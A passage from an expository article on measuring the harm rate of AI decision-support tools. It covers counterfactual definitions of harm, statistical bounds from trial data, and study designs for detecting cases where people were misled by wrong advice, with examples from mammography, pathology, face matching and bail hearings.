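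No set of weights is neutral, including one that treats all errors as equal. Richens and colleagues base the utility on the preferences of the person affected, so the weights should come from patients rather than from the hospital or the designer. If patients disagree, the analyst can report the result for several sets of weights.

### Harm as a share of all cases or of right answers

System B's 40 harmed cases are 4% of all 1,000 cases, but 5% of the 800 that the person would have got right alone. The second figure is the conditional harm rate. It is related to the harm rate H by

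**H = unaided accuracy × conditional harm rate**

The harm rate H is the better measure for a hospital that wants to know how many patients a system will harm. It also appears in the equation accuracy gain = R − H, and designers of prediction sets put a limit on it. But H is a poor way to compare people of different ability, because it depends on how often each person is right alone. Suppose a novice is right alone in 40% of cases and an expert in 90%, and a system misleads each of them in one in twenty of those cases. H is 2% for the novice and 4.5% for the expert, even though the expert is no easier to mislead and the conditional harm rate is 5% for both.

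The conditional harm rate was about 5.5% in the study of ear images, where the doctors working alone were right in 64% of cases, and 4.4% in the study of Barrett's oesophagus.

Experiments that deliberately give people wrong advice often report a third kind of rate, whose denominator contains only the wrongly advised cases. The Milan experiment's rate of 34% (61 of 180 cases) is an example. If a deployed system gave wrong ratings to 5% of mammograms, and radiologists responded in the same way, the harm would affect 34% of 5%, or 1.7%, of all cases.

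### Harm through delay and distraction

A system can make a decision worse even if its advice is good. It might delay an urgent diagnosis, or draw attention away from another part of the image. Prediction-set models leave these effects out because they assume that the system influences the person only through the list it shows.

Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, give a way to separate the paths. Let Y be the quality of the result, with higher values better, and let M be a factor that the system changes along the way, such as the doctor's attention. Y(1, M(0)) is the result with the system on but attention as it would be with the system off. Three comparisons give three harm rates:

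- Direct harm is the probability that Y(1, M(0)) is worse than Y(0, M(0)).
- Indirect harm is the probability that Y(1, M(1)) is worse than Y(1, M(0)).
- Total harm is the probability that Y(1, M(1)) is worse than Y(0, M(0)).

Direct and indirect harm do not add up to total harm. The following example, adapted to decision support from one by Yan and colleagues, has two equally large groups.

| | System off | Advice on, attention unchanged | System fully on |
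|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the cases | right | wrong | right |
| The other half | wrong | right | wrong |

In the first half, the advice would mislead the doctor if she paid her usual attention, but the alert makes her look again and she notices the mistake. In the second half, the advice would correct her, but the alert distracts her and she stays wrong. Direct and indirect harm are each 50%, but total harm is zero because every decision is the same with the system as without it.

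The decision whether to use the system should depend on total harm, since an error is just as bad for the patient whether it came from distraction or bad advice. A designer who wants to improve the system needs separate figures for the two causes. In the example, the advice and the alert need different fixes, and the total of zero would hide both problems.

The paths that matter vary between tasks. In the review of bowel cancer detection, detection programs lengthened examinations by an average of only 0.15 to 0.57 minutes, so delay is probably a minor concern there. Reduced attention may be a larger concern. In a letter published alongside that of van de Sande and colleagues, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the bowel wall when they had AI assistance. They infer that doctors wait for the program's marks instead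 of searching systematically. If so, a doctor could overlook an unmarked growth that she would have found alone, and an analyst who counted only wrong suggestions would miss this harm.

### A misleading colleague and a silent system

Two kinds of case raise problems for the comparison itself. In the first, a system misleads a doctor who would have been right if she had decided alone. With the system off, however, she would have asked a colleague, who would have misled her in the same way. She is wrong either way, so the formula gives zero harm, as it did when Alice stole Bob's golf clubs just before Eve could. Philosophers call this problem preemption.

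In the second case, a system fails to flag a tumour it could have flagged, and the doctor misses it, as she would have alone. The harm is again zero if the baseline is the doctor alone, but not if the baseline is a system that flags the tumour. This is the problem of omission, or of distinguishing harm from a failure to benefit.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, propose a rival definition that is meant to handle both problems. An action harms a person if

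1. the person's outcome has a lower utility than a default utility, which the analyst sets for the situation, and
2. the action, rather than some alternative action, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

"Caused" here means actual causation, which is broader than the test of whether the outcome would have been different without the action. The analyst may change the action while holding other variables at their actual values. In the first case, the colleague said nothing. If he stays silent and the system's advice is removed, the doctor decides alone and gets the case right, so the advice caused the error. If the default is a correct diagnosis, both conditions hold and the system harmed the patient.

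In the second case, an alert would have led to the right diagnosis, so the system's silence meets the second condition. Whether the silence harmed the patient then depends on the default. If the default is the doctor's unaided result, the patient's outcome is no worse than the default and there is no harm. If patients could expect the system to catch such tumours, there is harm. Beckers and colleagues make the same point with a customer who leaves no tip. This harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. They regard this flexibility as a strength because it shows exactly what people disagree about.

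Their definition also has a stricter form, which requires that the alternative would not have led to something worse. They describe a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence and slightly injures its driver, Bob, instead of hitting a stationary car and injuring him badly. If the only alternative was to do nothing, steering into the fence harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. If the car could have alerted Bob in time for him to avoid both collisions, steering into the fence strictly harmed him.

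Beckers and colleagues have two objections to the definition of harm used by Richens and colleagues. One is that a default action can never count as harmful. If a doctor prescribes the standard medicine, which is the default, and the patient has a rare and severe allergic reaction, comparing the prescription with itself gives zero harm. The other is that Richens and colleagues handle preemption by choosing which causal paths to include, without a principle for the choice, so a modeller could pick the paths that give the desired verdict.

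Richens and colleagues reply that the default action is only a point of comparison and need not be what the doctor ought to do. For the allergic patient, the obvious comparison is with no treatment, which gives a harm above zero. They also say that analysts must choose a baseline and a set of paths to measure any treatment effect, not just harm. Their reply answers the first objection better than the second, because stating the chosen paths lets others challenge them but gives no rule for choosing them.

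Their main counterargument is that causing a bad outcome is not enough for harm. They describe an officer who does not swim out to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter would have killed the soldier if the officer had tried, and another kills him because the officer doesn't. If the analyst holds the first sharpshooter's inaction fixed, the officer's decision is an actual cause of the death. The default utility must be higher than that of death, or the shooting would not count as harm. The rival definition therefore implies that the officer harmed the soldier, although he seems only to have failed to help.

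A silent system can lead to the same difficulty. Suppose a program designed to find lung tumours does not mention a broken rib. A colleague then wrongly persuades the doctor that the rib is intact, but would have kept quiet if the program had flagged the fracture. The colleague's mistake counts as harm only if the default is a correct diagnosis. With that default, the program's silence also counts as harm, although nobody expected it to look for fractures. Richens and colleagues can avoid this result by using a silent program as the baseline.

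Suppose a system misleads a doctor who would have been right alone, and that without the system the doctor would have asked a colleague and been misled anyway. Such cases are easier to handle in decision support than the philosophical dispute suggests, because the baseline can be chosen to suit the question. The system harmed the patient compared with the doctor working alone, but not compared with current practice, which includes asking the colleague. A hospital choosing between the system and current practice should use current practice as the baseline, since removing the system would not have saved this patient. An investigator who wants to know what caused the error has more reason to use the doctor alone as the baseline, or a test of actual causation.

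The rival definition is less suitable for measuring a harm rate. It lets the analyst compare an action with any alternative in the model, and Beckers and colleagues also published a quantitative version that uses the comparison with the greatest harm. Richens and colleagues point out that this version assigns harm to treatment 1 because treatment 2 is an alternative. In decision support, with a correct diagnosis as the default, it could count almost every aided error as harm, including errors the doctor would have made alone, because some other advice would usually have prevented them.

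## What data can show about the harm rate

A hospital that has chosen a baseline, a loss and a rate still has to find the rate's value. A randomised trial can't supply that value, because it measures unaided accuracy on one set of cases and aided accuracy on another.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives the example of a website that tests a new design and finds a 50% click rate with both the old and new versions. The new design may have changed nobody's behaviour, or it may have put off every user who would have clicked and won over every user who wouldn't have. The share of users put off could be anything from zero to a half, and even a test with unlimited users could not narrow that range.

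### The range that two accuracies allow

Write p for unaided accuracy and q for aided accuracy. A harmed case is right alone and wrong with the system, so the harm rate H can't exceed the share of cases that are right alone, p, or the share that are wrong with the system, 1 − q. For the lower limit, rearrange the identity for the accuracy gain, q − p = R − H, to get H = R + p − q. The rescue rate R can't be negative, so H is at least p − q. Together,

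**max{0, p − q} ≤ H ≤ min{p, 1 − q}**

Statisticians call these the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. With 80% unaided and 88% aided accuracy, the harm rate is between 0 and 12%. System A is at the lower end. At the upper end, the system corrects all 200 of her unaided errors, and all 120 of her aided errors are in cases she would have got right alone.

The same bounds apply to the Swedish mammography trial, in which sensitivity was 73.8% with double reading and 80.5% with AI support. If the cancers in the two groups were alike, the share of cancers that AI-supported reading missed but double reading would have caught was between 0% and 19.5%.

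The width of the range equals the smallest of four figures: people's accuracy and error rate when alone, and their accuracy and error rate with the system. The range therefore shrinks to a single number only if people are always right or always wrong, either alone or with the system. Kallus proves that when similar cases are grouped together, trial data alone determine the harm rate only if, in almost every group, at least one of the two accuracies is exactly 0% or 100%.

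Multiplying unaided accuracy by the aided error rate (80% × 12% = 9.6%) gives the harm rate only if being right alone is independent of being right with the system. But a blurred image is usually difficult with or without the system, so many of the errors in both conditions probably come from the same cases. That would make the harm rate lower than 9.6%, though the trial can't confirm it.

If outcomes have more than two levels, a treatment can be certain to harm some people even when the average outcome doesn't change. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, describe a hypothetical trial of strong antibiotics for latent tuberculosis. Without treatment, one sixth of patients die and the rest still have the latent disease. With treatment, half are cured with side effects and half develop a highly drug-resistant form, which is worse than the latent disease but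 better than death. Scored by rank on a six-point scale, the outcomes average 3.5 in both groups. Of the half who develop the resistant form, only those who would have died untreated are better off, and they make up at most one sixth of all patients. Treatment therefore harms at least one third of all patients. It harms at most one half, because the cured patients are better off than they would have been without it.

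### How subgroups narrow the range

An analyst can often learn more about the harm rate by comparing accuracies within groups of cases. Suppose 800 of 1,000 images come from a new scanner and 200 from an old one. With the system, accuracy rises from 80% to 95% on the new scanner's images and falls from 80% to 60% on the old scanner's.

| | Cases | Right alone | Right with the system | Fewest harmed | Most harmed |
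|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New scanner | 800 | 640 | 760 | 0 | 40 |
| Old scanner | 200 | 160 | 120 | 40 | 80 |
| Sum of the two groups | 1,000 | 800 | 880 | 40 | 120 |
| No split by scanner | 1,000 | 800 | 880 | 0 | 120 |

The overall accuracies are still 80% and 88%, but the harm rate is now at least 4%. The gains on new images can't cancel the losses on old ones, because they affect different patients.

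The split leaves the upper limit at 12%. To lower it, the analyst must find a group of images on which people make more errors with the system than they get right alone. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 images are so poor that people get only 20 right alone and 30 with the system. They make 70 errors with the system on these images, but at most 20 of those can be harm. On the other 900 images they make 50 errors with the system, all of which could be harm. The upper limit is then 20 + 50 = 70 cases, or 7%.

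Kallus's general result has the same form. The harm rate is

- at least the average over groups of max{0, unaided accuracy − aided accuracy}, and
- at most the average over groups of min{unaided accuracy, 1 − aided accuracy}.

He proves that these bounds are sharp, meaning that the data are consistent with every value between them and no others. A narrower range therefore requires finer groups or a further assumption.

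The groups can be based on anything that the system doesn't change, including facts that nobody knows at the time of the decision, such as the true diagnosis or whether the system's advice is right. Researchers can record whether the advice is right for the unaided cases too, by running the system without showing its output. Grouping cases by whether the advice is right is likely to be informative, because accuracy is most likely to fall when the advice is wrong.

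Kallus applied the bounds to a French experiment that compared three kinds of help for unemployed people: standard benefits, counselling by a public agency and counselling by private firms. The experiment measured whether each person found work within six months. Switching from private to public counselling would have slightly raised average employment, so the overall figures gave no evidence of harm. After Kallus accounted for the participants' characteristics, the lower limit on the harm rate and its entire confidence interval were above zero. The characteristics predicted employment rather poorly, but they were enough to show that the switch would leave some people without work who would otherwise have found it.

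Small groups can inflate the estimated minimum harm rate. Suppose that a system has no effect and people are right 80% of the time with or without it. An analyst divides the cases into 100 groups, with 50 aided and 50 unaided decisions in each. By chance, aided accuracy will look lower in about half of the groups. If the analyst adds up only these apparent losses, the estimated minimum is about 3%, although the true minimum is zero.

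Kallus avoids this by using one part of the data to predict which groups lose accuracy and another part to measure the loss. If the prediction wrongly includes a group that gains accuracy, the gain lowers the estimated minimum. The estimate is then too cautious but still a valid lower limit, apart from ordinary sampling error.

Even sharp bounds do not identify the people who were harmed. On the old scanner, at least 40 of the 160 answers that would have been right without the system became wrong with it, but we can't tell from the data which ones. Groups with falling accuracy are still a good place to start looking for them. The hospital could also switch the system off for the old scanner. In the example, this would raise overall accuracy to 92% and cut the maximum harm rate to 4%, and the system might then harm nobody.

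### When the person must choose from a list

With prediction sets, people's unaided decisions show how often the set would remove a right answer. They don't show how often someone who would have been right alone would choose wrongly from a set that includes the right answer. Straitouri and colleagues handle these cases with two assumptions, both of which express the idea that removing wrong answers makes a choice easier.

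The first is **counterfactual monotonicity**. Take two lists for the same case, both containing the true answer, one of which is part of the other. If the person would be right with the longer list, she would also be right with the shorter one, with everything else fixed. In the notation of the structural causal model, if y is in C_λ(x) and C_λ(x) is part of C_λ′(x), then

1{f_Ŷ(u, v, C_λ(x)) = y} ≥ 1{f_Ŷ(u, v, C_λ′(x)) = y}

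for every possible combination of person and case.

Deciding alone is the same as choosing from the full list. The assumption therefore implies that a person who is right alone stays right as long as the true answer is on the shorter list. Harm occurs exactly when she is right alone and the answer is missing:

**h_λ(x, y, ŷ) = 1{ŷ = y and y is not in C_λ(x)}**

This is their Proposition 1. With it, a designer can calculate the harm rate by counting cases in an archive of unaided decisions. Suppose 1,000 archived cases divide as follows at some threshold.

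| | True answer on the list | True answer missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Right alone** | 750 | 20 |
| **Wrong alone** | 200 | 30 |

Under counterfactual monotonicity, the system would harm the person in exactly 20 cases, so the harm rate is 2%.

The second assumption, **interventional monotonicity**, is weaker. It requires only that, among cases with the same features and the same true answer, people are at least as likely to decide correctly with the shorter list as with the longer one. Shortening the list may make some right decisions wrong, as long as it makes at least as many wrong decisions right.

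The 20 cases are then only a lower limit. (This limit needs neither assumption, since nobody can choose an answer that isn't on the list.) Proposition 2 gives the upper limit, and the proof takes two steps. Split the harmed cases into those where the answer is missing and those where it is present:

H = P(right alone, answer missing) + P(right alone, wrong with the list, answer present)

≤ P(right alone, answer missing) + P(wrong with the list, answer present)

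≤ P(right alone, answer missing) + P(wrong alone, answer present)

The first step drops the condition that the person was right alone, which can only add cases. The second step uses interventional monotonicity, under which people make no more errors with the list than they do alone, as long as the list contains the answer. In the example, the upper limit is 20 + 200 = 220 cases, so the harm rate lies between 2% and 22%.

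This range is too wide to be very useful. The harm rate would reach 22% only if the list corrected all 200 errors in the bottom left cell and caused 200 new ones in the cell above it. Straitouri and colleagues also found that the gap between the limits was often large. With the VGG19 classifier and the noisiest photographs they used, the upper limit was about 23% at every threshold, which is roughly how often their simulated participants were wrong alone. The formula gives this full unaided error rate even at λ = 1, where the system can do no harm.

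The middle line of the proof holds without any monotonicity assumption. It replaces the 200 unaided errors with the errors people make when using a list that contains the correct answer. If a test with aided decisions found 60 such errors in 1,000 cases, the upper limit would fall from 22% to 8%. The designer would have to let people use the system, but could do this with stored images.

### Testing the monotonicity assumptions

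No experiment can confirm counterfactual monotonicity, because it concerns what the same person would do with two different lists under identical conditions. For this reason, Straitouri and colleagues advise caution about relying on Proposition 1 when the stakes are high. An experiment can test interventional monotonicity, because it only compares success rates. If the test shows that interventional monotonicity is false, then counterfactual monotonicity is false too, because the success rate can't fall if no decision gets worse with a shorter list.

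Passing the test does not establish the counterfactual form of monotonicity. If a shorter list corrects ten people out of 100 and misleads five, the success rate rises by five percentage points, so interventional monotonicity holds. But Proposition 1 would not count the five who were misled.

Straitouri and colleagues tested the interventional form with 194,407 answers from 2,751 participants. The participants identified animals and objects in noisy photographs, and the data cover every list that the VGG19 classifier could produce for each photograph. Because there were too few answers to test each photograph by itself, the researchers sorted photographs with the same true answer into four levels of difficulty. They divided participants into a more and a less competent half and compared accuracy across lists of different lengths. They left out lists with a single answer, where a participant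 can't go wrong if that answer is true.

Shorter lists led to higher accuracy "as long as the classification task is not too easy". Most people classify easy photographs correctly whichever list they see, so an apparent exception to this pattern may be noise. But the exception could matter in medicine, where many cases are routine. If accuracy fell from 99% to 98% on 900 easy cases, at least nine people would be harmed even though every list contained the right answer.

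The test also averages over a whole group, whereas the assumption is about cases with the same features. The test could therefore miss a photograph on which short lists mislead people if the lists help on others in the group.

A likely source of such failures is a short list that keeps a tempting wrong answer. Suppose that 100 doctors look at a case of eczema and 90 diagnose it correctly. Of the other ten, eight choose psoriasis and two choose something else. A list containing only eczema and psoriasis rules out just two of the ten errors. It may also create new ones, because a doctor who hadn't considered psoriasis may take its presence on the list as a sign that the program has detected evidence for it. Its presence on the full list wouldn't suggest this, since that list includes every diagnosis.

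If 15 of the 90 doctors switch to psoriasis and the list corrects the two other errors, accuracy falls from 90% to 77%, and interventional monotonicity fails. The harm rate is then 15%, but Proposition 1 gives zero and the upper limit in Proposition 2 is only 10%. The limit based on aided decisions still holds, because the doctors make 23 errors with the list.

A designer should look for this harm where people and the classifier tend to confuse the same two answers. Tests with photographs of animals and household objects are weak evidence that it will be rare among doctors. A designer could check directly by showing some doctors the short list and others the full list, then comparing the two groups' accuracy for each pair of easily confused diagnoses.

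### When the system gives a single suggestion

A person who can reject the system's suggestion may still decide correctly when the suggestion is wrong. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, propose an assumption that suits such systems. **Counterfactual correctness** holds if, in any given case, a correct prediction leads to an outcome at least as good as an incorrect one would, regardless of how accurate the programs behind the two predictions are in general.

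They introduced the assumption for a different problem. A hospital that has run a randomised trial of one program may want to predict how an updated version would affect patients, without running another trial. The assumption implies that outcomes would be at least as good as in the trial where the new version corrects an error of the old one, and no better where it makes an error the old one didn't. Combined with further assumptions about how much people trust a program, this limits the new version's average outcome to a range.

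In a simulation based on records of 1,891 defendants in bail hearings, Zhang and colleagues estimated the effect of alerting judges to many more defendants than in the original trial. The outcome was a score from 0 to 1 that rewarded appearance in court and penalised the use of bail. Their estimated range, 0.43 to 0.76, contained the simulation's true value of 0.73. An earlier method that did not assume counterfactual correctness gave a range more than twice as wide. Because the researchers programmed the judges' behaviour, the simulation shows that the assumption can help narrow the range when it holds, but not whether real judges satisfy it.

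The range is for the average outcome, not the harm rate. Limiting the harm rate takes one more assumption, that a correct suggestion is also never worse than no suggestion. Harm can then occur only when the suggestion is wrong and the person would have been right alone:

**H ≤ P(right alone, suggestion wrong)**

A designer can calculate this limit from unaided decisions and the program's output on the same cases. System B's program is wrong in 120 of 1,000 cases, and the person would have got 40 of those right alone. The harm rate is therefore at most 4%, whereas the two accuracies alone give a limit of 12%. When every list contains a single answer, the limit equals the quantity in Proposition 1. The person is harmed in all 40 cases if they must take that answer, but could avoid some of the harm if they may reject it.

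Zhang and colleagues also give a test that can refute counterfactual correctness. It requires a trial that randomly assigned cases to two programs. The analyst selects the cases in which the first program was right and the second was wrong, then compares average outcomes between the two programs. If outcomes were better with the second program, by more than chance would explain, the assumption is false. Random assignment makes the two groups of cases alike, so if a correct prediction never led to a worse outcome than an incorrect one in any case, it couldn't do so on average.

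In their framework, a group without the system can stand in for a program that never raises an alert. The idea can therefore be applied to the British mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues. Such a program is always right on healthy images, so counterfactual correctness implies that readers should do at least as well on them alone as with a false prompt. They did better with the false prompts. This pattern would refute counterfactual correctness, but the evidence is weak because the readers' habits may have changed in the six weeks between the two readings.

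In the same experiment, when the tool missed a cancer, the readers were much less likely to catch it than they had been without the tool. They may have taken the absence of a prompt as evidence that the image was normal. This is a reason to doubt an optional assumption that Zhang and colleagues use to connect the group without the system to a new program. They assume that when a program makes a neutral prediction, such as raising no alert, people behave as if there were no program. An analyst who relied on this assumption would overlook these missed cancers.

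The researchers in the study of Barrett's oesophagus believed that correct suggestions may also do harm, because doctors who distrust the program may change a right answer to a wrong one. If the researchers are right, the limit on H above is too low for those doctors. If such changes are only variation between two readings, the limit could still hold.

Like the test for prediction sets, the test of counterfactual correctness compares averages. If correct predictions help 20 people and mislead 10 others, the assumption fails for those 10, but the test won't detect it. A pass also applies only to the programs in the trial, and people may respond differently to a later one. The method requires the true answer for every case, or a good account of why some are missing, and it assumes that the prediction doesn't change that answer. These conditions are easier to meet for a diagnosis that doctors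 can confirm later than for a bail hearing, where nobody can observe whether a defendant who had to post bail would have returned to court without it.

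## Designing a study that shows who was misled

To fill in the four-group table, a researcher needs two decisions on every case, one with the system and one without. Only two of the three commonly used designs produce these pairs.

| Design | What the data show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups decide with and without the system | two accuracies, and so a range for the harm rate | no pairs of decisions |
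| The same people decide the same cases twice, with a gap between | a pair of decisions for every case | people change some answers whether or not they have the system |
| People answer, see the advice, and answer again | a pair of decisions minutes apart | answering first may change how people treat the advice |

### Separate groups

In a trial with separate groups, each person decides a case only once, either with or without advice, so memory of the case can't distort the comparison. Random assignment makes the groups alike, and people see the advice as they would in ordinary use. But because researchers never see both decisions from the same person on the same case, they can only narrow the harm rate to a range.

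Each person can also judge some cases alone and others with the system. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked 94 people whether the two photographs in each of 192 pairs showed the same man. Each person judged 48 pairs alone and 144 with a face-recognition program's prediction. They rotated which pairs people judged alone, so about a quarter of the participants judged any given pair without a prediction.

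The analyst can then treat each pair as a subgroup, which can narrow the range for the harm rate, as the split by scanner can. But with only about 23 unaided answers per pair, some drops in accuracy will be due to chance, so the analyst would need the precaution that Kallus takes with small groups.

### Two readings of the same case

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They worked alone first, then repeated the task two weeks later with a program's estimates. DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers scored an answer as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%.

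In 38 of the 560 pairs of answers, or about 7%, a right answer became wrong when the program's estimate was wrong. In 29 pairs, a wrong answer became right when the program was right. Yet the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average with the program, so whether the program seems to have helped depends on how error is measured.

The researchers attribute all 38 changes for the worse to automation bias, but some might have happened without the program, because an expert who estimates 27% one day may well estimate 23% two weeks later.

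Changes from right to wrong can be common even without a system. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time, independently at each reading. She will be right the first time and wrong the second in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of cases. She will also go from wrong to right in 16% of cases, so her accuracy stays at 80%. If she had a system at the second reading that didn't affect her answers, a researcher who counted every change from right to wrong as harm would still report a harm rate of 16%.

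Real readings are not independent, because some cases are easier than others. If she always gets 600 of 1,000 cases right and has an even chance on each of the other 400, her accuracy is still 80%, but only 10% of cases are expected to go from right to wrong between two readings. Her accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how many changes to expect.

A researcher can measure them by adding a repeated unaided arm. Everyone first decides every case alone. After the gap, the researcher randomly assigns the cases to either a second unaided decision or a decision with the system. The table gives invented results per 1,000 cases in each arm.

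| First answer | Cases | Right alone again | Wrong alone again | Right with the system | Wrong with the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 800 | 700 | 100 | 670 | 130 |
| Wrong | 200 | 100 | 100 | 160 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 830 | 170 |

With the system, 130 right answers became wrong, but 100 would have done so anyway. The difference of 30 cases, or 3%, is a lower limit on the harm rate at the second reading. Among cases that the person first got right, accuracy was lower with the system than without it, and random assignment rules out explanations other than chance. This is the subgroup method described earlier, with cases grouped by the first answer. Overall accuracy rose from 80% to 83%, which by itself would give a lower limit of zero.

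However, the harm rate could be higher than 3%. The system may have prevented some of the 100 lapses that would have happened anyway, and each lapse it prevented would hide one harmed case. It may also have misled her on some of the 100 cases that she first got wrong but would have got right on a second look. The upper limit is 130 + 40 = 170 cases, or 17%.

The subtraction is valid only if both arms have the same people, similar cases and the same gap. A figure from another study can't be used, because its cases may differ in difficulty, and people's answers vary more on difficult cases. If the result is negative, this comparison provides no evidence of harm, but some harm may still have occurred.

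A repeated unaided arm would also help resolve the disagreement over why some doctors abandoned a correct diagnosis even though the AI agreed with it. If they did this just as often without the AI, ordinary variation would be enough to explain it. If they did it more often with the AI, distrust of the AI would be a more plausible explanation.

### An answer before and after the advice

Shortening the gap to a few minutes leaves less time for a person's judgement to change on its own. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) used this design with 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy and 702 members of the public. Participants identified a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

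People may still change their minds simply because they get a second chance to answer. A researcher can measure this effect by asking some participants to answer again without advice, and then subtract it as with the repeated unaided arm.

The harder problem is that many systems show their advice before the person answers. A person who has already committed to an answer may have thought more carefully about the case, or may want to defend that answer. Either would make her less likely to follow wrong advice, so the study would understate the harm in ordinary use. But asking her for a second answer may suggest that the first was wrong, which would make the study overstate the harm.

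Results differ on how much it matters whether people answer before or after seeing the advice. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier experiments. In one by Buçinca and colleagues on the ingredients of meals, people coped better with wrong advice if they had answered before seeing it. In one by Green and Chen on defendants' risk, people who first made their own prediction had the most accurate final predictions.

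Agudo and colleagues found a smaller difference in their own experiments. They asked 150 people in Spain to judge three criminal cases from witness statements, with help from a fictitious AI that was wrong about the last case. Of the 74 people who judged that case before seeing the AI's assessment, 49 were right at first and 32 were right afterwards, so at least 17 of the 74 (23%) went from right to wrong. Of the 76 people who saw the AI's assessment first, 26 were right while it was on the screen.

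Final accuracy was 43% for those who answered first and 34% for those who saw the advice first, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second experiment with 260 people, 31% of those who answered first and 30% of those who saw the advice first were right about all three cases on which the AI was wrong. Agudo and colleagues conclude that wrong advice does damage even after an accurate first judgement. But neither experiment was large enough to rule out a difference of ten percentage points between the two orders.

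Of the people who had not yet seen the AI's assessment, 66% were right. Of those who saw it first, 34% were right with the assessment in view, and 37% were right when they later gave a judgement without it on the screen. If an analyst treated the 37% as unaided accuracy, the AI would seem to have done almost no harm.

If a system normally shows its advice before users answer, the researcher should add a group that sees it in that order. If this group's final accuracy matches that of the people who answered before seeing the advice, the change of order probably hasn't distorted the harm rate much. A large difference would mean that the pairs of answers are a poor guide to how the system affects its users.

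### How many suggestions should be wrong

A good system is rarely wrong, so a study that uses its real output may contain few cases in which it could mislead anyone. Researchers therefore often plant extra errors. A study with planted errors measures susceptibility, which is how often people follow wrong advice when they get it.

Multiplying this by the system's real error rate, as in the earlier calculation for the Milan experiment, gives the harm rate from wrong advice only if people respond to each error the same way when errors are rare. Evidence suggests they don't. Kokje and colleagues describe an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which people first saw only correct predictions and received feedback on their own answers. They then relied on the program more and made more mistakes when it was wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that also found more automation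 bias with consistently accurate systems. A study with many planted errors may therefore make people suspicious and understate how likely they are to follow each error in practice.

The kind of error matters too. If researchers invent a wrong suggestion for an easy case, most people would have been right alone, so the suggestion could mislead more of them, but the error is also easier to spot. Rosbach and colleagues used real errors from a working program. The program had been trained on one collection of images, while the study drew on three, and it made substantial errors on about half of the images. A laboratory that used the program only on images like those it was trained on might see far fewer errors.

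The alternative is to keep the natural error rate and recruit more people. In the face-matching experiment, the program was wrong on about 7% of pairs, so each participant saw only 10 or 11 wrong predictions. Together, the 94 participants made nearly 1,000 decisions with wrong advice, but these involved only 14 pairs of faces, a small sample of the errors such a program can make.

### An independent true answer

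The true answer must come from a source that the system has not influenced. The face-matching researchers had the best kind of source, because the databases recorded whether both photographs showed the same man. Rosbach and colleagues relied on cell labels that at least one expert pathologist had reportedly checked. In the Spanish experiments, the "right" verdict was the one that earlier volunteers thought the witness statements supported.

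A study can miss harm if the experts who set the true answers have seen the system's output. System B, for example, can arise when a person adopts every suggestion from a program that is right in 880 of 1,000 cases. If each case had only two possible answers and a panel of experts also accepted the program's answer every time, the person's aided accuracy would seem to be 100%, and the study would count her 40 harmed cases as rescues.

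Even random mistakes in the answer key distort the harm rate. With two possible answers, a mistake causes a harmed case to be counted as rescued, or a rescued case as harmed. System B has a harm rate of 4% and a rescue rate of 12%. If 5% of the answer key is wrong at random, the measured harm rate is 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 12% = 4.4%.

### When outcomes appear only after some decisions

Sometimes the decision determines whether anyone learns the true answer. In a bail hearing, the court finds out how an arrestee behaves when released without bail only if the judge releases him that way. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It also arises in medicine when doctors order a biopsy only for patients they suspect of having cancer.

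*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows how a randomised trial can still measure the change in a judge's error rate. In this study, a judge errs by releasing someone without bail who then misbehaves, or by imposing bail on someone who would have behaved without it. Misbehaviour can mean missing a court date, committing a new crime or committing a new violent crime, and the study analyses each separately.

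Their method needs three main assumptions:

- Chance decides whether the judge sees the program's recommendation, at least among similar cases.
- The recommendation affects the arrestee's behaviour only through the judge's decision. This would fail if the judge told him that a program had rated him as dangerous.
- A recommendation in one case does not affect decisions in others. The researchers used only first arrests to make this more credible.

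Random assignment makes the share of arrestees who would behave if released without bail the same in both groups, apart from chance. If the judge releases more of these people without bail in one group, she must be imposing bail on fewer of them in that group. The invented figures below are per 1,000 arrestees.

| | Judge alone | Judge with the program | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, behaved | 600 | 620 | +20 |
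| Released, misbehaved | 150 | 140 | −10 |
| Given bail, would have behaved | unknown | unknown | −20 |
| Given bail, would have misbehaved | unknown | unknown | +10 |

The second and third rows contain the errors. Their total falls by 30 cases, so the error rate falls by 3 percentage points, although nobody knows what that rate was in either group.

The two kinds of error need not count equally. If an unnecessary bail order is ℓ times as bad as a mistaken release, the change in expected loss is

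**change in mistaken releases − ℓ × change in correct releases**

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the two kinds of error can harm different people. In lending, a default mainly hurts the lender, while a wrongful refusal hurts the applicant. Writing down ℓ makes the trade-off between these harms explicit.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to 1,891 cases from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The program rated each arrestee's risk, mainly from criminal history and age, and recommended either cash bail or release on a signature, which requires no deposit. Seeing the recommendations did not significantly change the judge's error rate for any of the three kinds of misbehaviour. The program alone would have imposed much more unnecessary bail than the judge did. The data were interim, and the researchers present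 the analysis as an illustration of the method, not as the trial's final result.

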